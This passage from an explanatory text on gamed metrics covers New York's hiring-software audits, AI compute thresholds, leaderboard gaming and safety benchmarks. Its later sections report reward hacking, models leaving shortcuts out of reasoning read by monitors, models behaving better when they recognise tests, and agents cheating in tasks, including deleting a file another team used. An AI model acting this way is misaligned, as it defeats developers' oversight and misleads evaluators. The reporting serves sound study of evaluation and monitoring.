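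Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though they accept that this case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28 percent. The audits don't contain the information needed to tell which figure is closer to the truth, and DCWP forbids auditors from filling the gap by inferring applicants' race or sex.

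Auditors may also use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and DCWP has set no standards for such data. About 16 percent of the reports used test data. In some cases the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such scores tend to be similar across groups, whatever the real tool does.

One auditor declared whether tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Employers or vendors hire the auditors, which creates a conflict of interest that independent audits of frontier AI developers could also face.

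Using random scores is close to gaming, because it produces a reassuring impact ratio that is unrelated to how the tool performs. But Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of the problems to breaking the rules. The law allowed most of the weaknesses, so the impact ratio as the city defined it was mainly a poor indicator from the start.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had received very few complaints. The auditors tested the system by calling 311, the city's helpline, with complaints of their own. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of these calls went to the wrong place and never reached DCWP. The helpline advised one caller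 to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out bias audits itself.)

DCWP had also checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted the results. These violations are unproven, and lawyers could probably dispute some of them. Still, DCWP's lower count deserves less trust because the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

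The choice of companies was a bigger problem than the miscount. DCWP took the 32 from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified companies with published audits. Even a perfect review of the 32 would have missed companies that used hiring software and posted no audit, which is the most basic way to break the law.

### Why so few people complained

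To complain, an applicant has to know that software screened the application, suspect that the employer has no valid audit, and get the complaint to the right agency. Suppose employers screen 1,000 applicants unlawfully, one in 20 realises something is wrong, and one in five of those calls the helpline. If the helpline misdirects three-quarters of those ten callers, DCWP hears from two or three people. Knowing that software was used is probably the hardest step, because an employer that posts no audit may well give applicants no notice either.

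DCWP took the low number of complaints as reassuring. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints and would keep to an "education-first approach". Mayuga's *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) also acknowledges that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this. The low number of complaints also gave the city little reason to provide more resources.

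DCWP replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and software demonstrations more. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. The first refusal matters most because DCWP was relying on the number of complaints as evidence of compliance, and it had just learned that most test calls never reached it.

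### A stricter agency since 2026

DCWP has become much more aggressive since Sam Levine took over as commissioner in January 2026. *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), an April review by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes action over hotel fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies, but none under Local Law 144. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency had more money, more staff and a new research division by November, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

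The research division could look for violations without waiting for complaints, but it would still need to know which employers to examine. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the regulator, which would keep them in a public archive. The archive would stop employers from quietly replacing old results, but it would not reveal employers that wrongly believe, or pretend to believe, that the law doesn't apply to them. To find those employers, the city could require all employers above a certain size to declare whether they use hiring software and how much weight they give it, and treat a missing declaration as a violation in itself.

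Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's framework but requires notice to applicants rather than bias audits. Neither state could learn much from New York's results because, as Wright and colleagues point out, researchers cannot tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced or increased discrimination.

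## Training compute thresholds

Several governments apply their strictest AI rules to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. This test leaves less room for judgement than New York's law on hiring software, which let each employer decide whether its software was covered. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The count measures what went into a model, and lawmakers use it to guess what the model can do.

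### Why lawmakers chose compute

The guess has some basis in scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between the compute used in training and the resulting model's performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two practical advantages besides the figure's early availability. Companies that rent out computing power could in principle check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects developers with the money to comply. Erben and colleagues conclude that no other measure available before release does better on all these counts.

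The main thresholds bring different duties:

| Rule | Training compute | Developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10²³ FLOP, as a guide | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | In addition, notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft |
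| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and keep to it |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the federal government (revoked in January 2025) |

The American order set its threshold for models trained on biological sequences at a thousandth of the general figure, so its drafters evidently did not treat compute by itself as a measure of danger.

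In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that the model will. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The extra duties end if the Commission agrees, but otherwise they apply from when the model crossed the threshold, so a developer can't delay them by making a weak objection.

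The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Estimating a model's training compute

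A common estimate needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. To make a prediction, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

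Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 63 percent of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk doesn't apply. The same model would exceed that threshold if the developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. It would need about 240 trillion to reach California's threshold.

A "mixture-of-experts" model sends each token through only some of its parameters, and only those count in the formula. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Somebody who put all 400 billion into the formula would get 3.6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

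The other method starts from the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 18 days, and each chip averages 40 percent of its maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The total is about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the first estimate. But if the chips really averaged 65 percent, the total would be just over 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two methods to check the figures developers declare, since a false figure would have to fit both the model's design and its hardware use.

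Even an accurate count depends on which computation is included. The EU threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, and developers now often use one model to write training data for another, or merge several models into one. Erben and colleagues recommend counting by default all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. Without a shared rule, two honest developers could report different totals for the same work.

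### How the threshold ages

The Institute for Law and AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows the idea from research on AI systems. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that it would earn them by finishing the course. Instead it drove in circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly while hitting other boats and sometimes catching fire. A figure in a statute can likewise be a poor specification of what legislators want.

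American export controls on supercomputers show how a reasonable figure can become misspecified. The government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as any machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary computers made abroad soon became much faster, so the limit hurt American exporters while protecting less and less. The Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, to 7,000 in 1996 and to 12,300 in 1999. It raised the limit three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000, more than 400 times the original figure.

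In the late 1990s, it became possible to link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone could then get around the limit, wherever the government set it, by combining machines that fell below it. The controls stayed in force until 2006. According to the article, the metric had by then borne no significant relation to their purpose for nearly seven years.

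Two trends make training compute thresholds less accurate over time. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to train models above the threshold, so the rule covers models that are no longer exceptional. Better training methods also achieve the same ability with less compute, so the rule misses models whose abilities would once have required compute above the threshold. Between 2017 and 2021, for example, the cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5.

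The largest training runs have also grown quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives a doubling time of about six months for the compute used to train frontier systems. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, so California's threshold, which is ten times the EU's, would become outdated about 20 months later.

Developers can also improve a model's results after training by using more compute for each answer. The model can reason at greater length, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can work longer on each answer. The lower figure is a tenth of the EU's threshold. The example shows the direction of the effect, but its size will vary by task. The extra compute makes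 each answer more expensive, which matters much less to someone who needs one dangerous answer than to a company serving millions of customers.

A developer may build a small, efficient model that reasons for a long time simply because customers want one, without intending to game the threshold.

### Staying below the line on purpose

A developer could also arrange its work to keep a model under the threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, because it complies with a law's wording but defeats its purpose. As in the Soviet nail factory example, the developer can game the measure while reporting an accurate figure.

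Most of the routes they describe are ordinary development methods. A developer might choose a smaller model that performs about as well as a larger one. It might use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that much of the small model's ability comes from computation used for the large one. Or it might spread training over many devices in different places, which makes the total hard to establish and gives the developer an excuse for not knowing that it crossed the threshold. Ansari's *Beyond Training* cites other methods, including fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, and relying on extra computation when the model is used.

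There is no documented case of a developer using any of these routes to escape a legal compute threshold. Many developers distil models and build small ones, but that shows only that the methods work. Yew and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that avoision under the AI Act was still little documented, and relied largely on precedents from other fields.

US export controls on AI chips provide a real example of a company designing around a related threshold. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. A year later the department extended its controls to those chips, with a rule that took effect in less than a week. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a cut-off, "I'm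 going to control it the very next day". Regulators could see what Nvidia was selling, but a training run takes place inside a data centre, and they may learn its size only from the developer.

The benefit to a developer of staying below the EU threshold is uncertain. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. That would matter to a start-up, but it is well under 1 percent of $100 million, the training-cost threshold in California's vetoed bill SB 1047. For the largest developers, avoiding delay, outside scrutiny and the risk of fines would be stronger motives. Those motives have grown since August 2026, so the lack of documented cases before then is only mildly reassuring.

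A cluster of models just below 10²⁵ FLOP that appeared after the EU adopted that threshold would be one sign that developers were avoiding it. Looking for such a cluster requires reliable compute figures, and few are public. Erben and colleagues observe that, of the reasoning-model developers they discuss, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation. A model may also fall just below the threshold by chance or because its developer ran out of money.

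### Who checks the count

The EU, the American order and the UK's voluntary scheme all relied on figures from developers. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none had an independent technical way to verify those figures or detect undeclared training runs.

Some checks are already feasible. Cloud companies keep billing records of how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its pattern of power and network use, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests. But those tests were run under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tried the software on customers who disguise their work. One provider's billing records don't cover work that a developer runs in its own data centres or with other providers.

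A counter built into each chip would be the closest equivalent to the portable instrument used to catch Volkswagen. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but these counters are designed for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. In the meantime, Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

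### The defence of a crude filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms and defend the thresholds only as a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues mention a similar rule in the United States, where banks with at least $250 billion in assets face heightened supervision. A bank's size helps a regulator decide where to send its examiners, even though it doesn't show whether the bank is sound.

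Flagging an unremarkable model does far less harm than missing a dangerous one. If 30 models exceed the threshold and ten turn out to be unremarkable, the developers of those ten have to do some paperwork and argue for an exemption. If one dangerous model falls below the threshold, it may go unexamined until it causes harm. This favours a fairly low threshold with an easy exemption process, together with another way to catch the models it misses.

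The defence depends on compute being at least loosely related to risk. Ansari's *Beyond Training* cites Hooker's argument that the relationship is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Bommasani and colleagues add that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, and that the compute figure does not reflect how a developer distributes its model. These objections are decisive against treating 10²⁵ FLOP as a boundary between safe and unsafe models. They are weaker against using it as a filter, which can be useful despite many mistakes, provided officials never take a low figure as evidence of safety.

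A compute threshold could be used to select the most advanced models or to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. Erben and colleagues would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the compute needed for any fixed level of ability keeps changing. Regulators should then raise the threshold as training runs grow, but to catch every model with a dangerous ability they would have to lower it as training became more efficient, so a single threshold can't serve both aims. The EU's definition of systemic risk fits the first aim, since it refers to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after 20 others have overtaken it, and thresholds based on tested abilities are better suited to that risk.

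### How the EU can correct its threshold

The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technological developments make this necessary. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, which it adopts under powers the law gives it, without reopening the Act for amendment. This is incremental governance in the sense used earlier, but the Commission has been slow to adjust the threshold.

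Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶, according to Ansari's paper on hardware. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold within months. In September, Ansari's *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

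A higher threshold would spare the Commission from examining many ordinary models. It would also exempt some models from the extra duties without any test of their safety, and some of its advocates are governments with companies to protect. The pressure that Campbell described can affect the choice of threshold as well as the compute count.

The Commission's power to designate individual models makes it less attractive to stay just below the compute threshold. It can place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP under the stricter rules if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission lists the number of users, results in ability tests and access to tools among the possible grounds. A developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore can't be sure of avoiding the stricter rules. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation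 if it has new reasons. The European Commission's *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. Outsiders could check whether a prominent model is missing from the list.

The Commission's guidelines also cover models that one company builds by modifying another's. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from did. A company therefore cannot avoid the basic duties by deriving a smaller model from a general-purpose one, though this rule does not by itself make the smaller model a systemic-risk model.

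A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original compute for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the EU's AI Office assumed that no modification of a model then in operation was large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties.

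The one-third rule spares the many small companies that adapt models for their own customers, but it allows larger modifications when the original model was trained with more compute. If a developer trained the original with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without meeting the criterion, which is twice the amount that would bring a new model under the stricter rules.

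## Benchmark scores and leaderboards

Test scores are closer than training compute to what regulators want to know, because they measure what a finished model does. But a developer can raise a score without making a better model. In April 2025 Meta released the Llama 4 family of models and announced a score that put one of them, Maverick, second on Chatbot Arena, then the best-known public ranking of AI models. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released for download. When the leaderboard's operators added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

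### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Anyone can type a prompt into Chatbot Arena, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A simple average of wins would favour models that had met weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each player's strength from paired contests. If A and B are the ratings of two models, then leaving ties aside:

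probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the votes, and one with a 17-point lead about 52 percent. The method can compare two models that were never matched directly by using their results against shared opponents. But it assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests and concluded that the assumption was false. The leaderboard's operators had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before Llama 4 came out. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and the researchers found no privately tested models from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which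 competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and say their own experience of submitting models prompted the study.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a model's true rating is 1,200, and its developer enters three identical copies. The copies score 1,190, 1,202 and 1,211 because they happen to get different prompts and voters. Their average, 1,201, is close to the true rating. If the developer publishes only the 1,211, its model appears to beat an equally good rival that entered once and scored 1,200.

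This bonus grows as a developer enters more copies. The table is based on the assumption that luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rough estimate from the Arena's margins of error of about 20 points.

| Identical copies entered | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

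Meta's 27 versions were presumably not identical, so choosing the best would also have picked out one that voters actually preferred. If the versions' true ratings vary as much as luck does, the best of 27 will score about 28 points above their average, and about 14 of those points will reflect a higher true rating. This is the same regressional effect as in the aptitude test. The size of the bonus in practice is uncertain. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

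### Training for the voters

A company whose models appear often on the Arena collects many prompts from the Arena's users. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7 percent. The researchers then trained models on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the win rate on a test that resembles the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the models improved little on other tasks.

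That is a form of gaming. The experiment shows that a company could raise its ranking this way, but not that any company did so on purpose. A developer that trains on its users' prompts to please those users would get the same benefit.

The operators responded first to the Llama 4 case, saying that Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected from developers, that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters, and that they were updating their rules. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, they disputed its accuracy and refused to publish the scores of unreleased models because, they said, the public could not try those models. They were more open to changing how often each model appears. They had already promised consistent rates in December 2024, but in the following months Singh and colleagues saw single models from Google and OpenAI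 appear in up to 34 percent of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3 percent for the start-up Reka.

Singh and colleagues wanted the operators to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. The limit would achieve little by itself, since a company could still test 27 versions in nine rounds. Publishing every score would show readers how many versions a company tested to get its best score. A simpler way to reduce the effect of luck is to rate the released model only on votes cast after the company has chosen it. This would not help if the company had trained the model to suit the voters.

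### When the answers leak

Many benchmarks use a fixed set of questions rather than voters, and models can learn the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was a standard feature of model launches until OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, probably because the problems and solutions were public and had ended up in training data.

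The flaws made scores too low and the leaked answers made them too high, so nobody could tell whether a given score was overstated or understated. The audit covered only problems that the model had trouble with, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark may be much smaller. An AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, can also find an answer during the test. NIST, the American standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the situation the test imitates.

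Small differences in score between leading models are often meaningless. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks in which 29 could no longer separate the best models well. Readers need estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests to tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or chance, but the survey also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks in which only 16 percent used either to compare results.

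### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Companies also publish benchmark scores as evidence that their models are safe. In 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether such scores measured anything beyond general ability. For each of many models, they combined the results of ordinary ability tests into a single score, then compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores rose closely with ability, though others did not. The researchers warned that companies could therefore present general progress as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

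Suppose models that score 60 for ability average 70 on a truthfulness benchmark, and models that score 80 for ability average 85. A company replaces a model that scores 60 for ability and 70 for truthfulness with one that scores 80 and 84. It can advertise a 14-point gain in safety, although the new model scores one point below the average for models of the same ability. The gain may still be good for users. But a regulator who wants to know whether the company's safety work had any effect should look at the one-point shortfall instead of the 14-point gain.

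A more recent review of 210 safety benchmarks, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem goes beyond this overlap with ability. It found that 81 percent tested only for known risks, for example with a fixed list of harmful prompts, and only two looked for risks that nobody had anticipated. The main or only result was a pass or failure rate in 79 percent of the benchmarks. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction. A benchmark that counts a rude joke and instructions for a weapon as one failure each has the same defect as BP's injury rate, which gave a death the same weight as a bad sprain.

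A failure rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a rough correction:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

One exposure estimate for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, uses refusal rates of 97.8 percent for requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent for hateful or toxic requests. The model failed to refuse hateful or toxic requests about twice as often, and these requests are also nearly three times as common. The estimated exposure is therefore about six times as high, at one in 15,000 requests compared with one in 90,000. The estimate doesn't measure which failure does more harm. Gaming the refusal rate would also distort it, since a developer could push the rate to 100 percent with a model that refuses everything, including harmless questions.

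### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, usually with the help of another model, for signs of "reward hacking", or taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that reading the reasoning could catch far more shortcuts than watching a model's actions alone. It also found that if developers penalised the reasoning itself, models could learn to leave out their intentions and continue taking shortcuts.

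Google later produced a similar result by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google reported the case alongside its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, but the run was a small one and not part of any model it released. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

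- Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the answers associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end, then by Google's percentages it mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end. The number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A supervisor who counted only the mentions would think that shortcuts had fallen by a tenth when they had risen by a quarter. The example is rough because Google's three figures measure different things. A supervisor who only searched for suspicious words would have been misled much more.

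Campbell's first law applies here even though nobody intended to deceive. The reasoning was informative because training did not depend on its content. Once the penalty applied to the reasoning, a model could score better either by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and training reinforced whichever worked. The police in Campbell's example could likewise improve their figures by solving more burglaries or by recording fewer complaints.

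The penalty fairly clearly caused the missing words, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar Google run where the reasoning was not an input to the penalty. The evidence for Campbell's second law is weaker. Shortcuts became more common, but models often find more of them as training goes on, and it is unclear from the published passage whether shortcuts increased less in the comparison run.

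The same kind of accident has happened at other companies. According to Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's investigation, some of OpenAI's recent training exposed models' reasoning to the systems that graded them, and the same happened in 8 percent of the training episodes for three of Anthropic's models. OpenAI found no sign that the exposure had made the reasoning less informative, and the review mostly agrees with its analysis. The damage in Google's run was therefore not inevitable, and probably depends on how strong the pressure is and how long it lasts. But a developer may not know whether its own training has done such damage. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that researchers could see bad behaviour and wrongly think it unintentional because misleading reasoning hid the model's intention.

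### What a pass means when a model recognises the test

Some models can detect, at least sometimes, that they are being tested. OpenAI has published examples of model reasoning that mentions possible hidden tests, or whether a monitor will detect that the model has broken an instruction. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on whether the model recognises evaluations and deliberately underperforms in them. A model can learn to recognise tests in ordinary training, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so.

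A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks and 10 percent of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80 percent of its tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2 percent. If the next model misbehaves just as often in real tasks but recognises 90 percent of its tests, they will measure 1 percent, and the company can truthfully report that it has halved the rate of misbehaviour in testing.

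A failure is good evidence of a problem, since the model misbehaved even under test. A pass is weaker evidence of safety, and it becomes weaker as models get better at recognising tests. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but this works only if that reasoning still reflects what the model is thinking, which is another reason not to penalise models for what they write there. Testers can also compare test results with records of how the model behaves in real use. This resembles the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, but outsiders need the AI company's permission to see most of the records.

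### Gray Swan's cheating rates

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models perform in its own safety tests. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

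| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck, but luck could explain the difference between the two OpenAI models, which would amount to three cases in 1,000 runs. Each figure is also an average that counts every kind of cheating equally, so a model that rarely cheats could still do the most damage when it does.

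Gray Swan has some protection against gaming. It writes the tests, runs them and publishes every result, so a company can't enter 27 versions and publish only one score. It keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking their quality. It collects attacks for its safeguard tests through public contests. The latest series offers $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Contestants earn money by finding failures, so their incentive is the opposite of the developers'.

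The tracker is too new for anyone to know whether companies are training their models to do well on it. It will become a target if companies advertise their cheating rates, or if customers and regulators start to require a particular rate. The clearest sign of gaming would be a model that improves on the tracker but not on unfamiliar tests of the same behaviour. If a company's cheating rate fell from 8 to 2 percent on the existing 25 scenarios but stayed at 8 percent on 25 new ones, most of the improvement would be specific to the test. It would also be suspicious if results clustered just below a required rate, or if models recognised the test in more runs than before.

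Gray Swan could make the first comparison itself by regularly adding scenarios and publishing the results for old and new ones separately. Outsiders could use other measurements, such as those from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which also counts cheating in its evaluations. It uses an automated monitor that reads each model's reasoning and actions, and the institute treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If models learned to leave their shortcuts out of their reasoning, as in Google's training run, the monitor would probably miss more of them, and both organisations could report less cheating even if it had increased.

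## Capability thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Since 2023 Anthropic has tested its own models to decide how strictly to safeguard them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first frontier safety framework from an AI company. Until February 2026 the policy was widely understood to commit Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic ran most of the tests and interpreted the results, so it was in effect deciding whether to halt its own business. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led a rewrite of the policy, describes strong pressure inside the company to find that its models had not reached the higher thresholds.

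### The if-then design

The original policy committed Anthropic to introducing a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and against theft of a model's weights if the model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its early models needed ASL-2, and more capable ones would need ASL-3. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

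When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said it had hoped that staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and that other companies would adopt similar policies. It had also hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and competitors to act. Karnofsky, who developed the idea with the evaluator METR before joining Anthropic, says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

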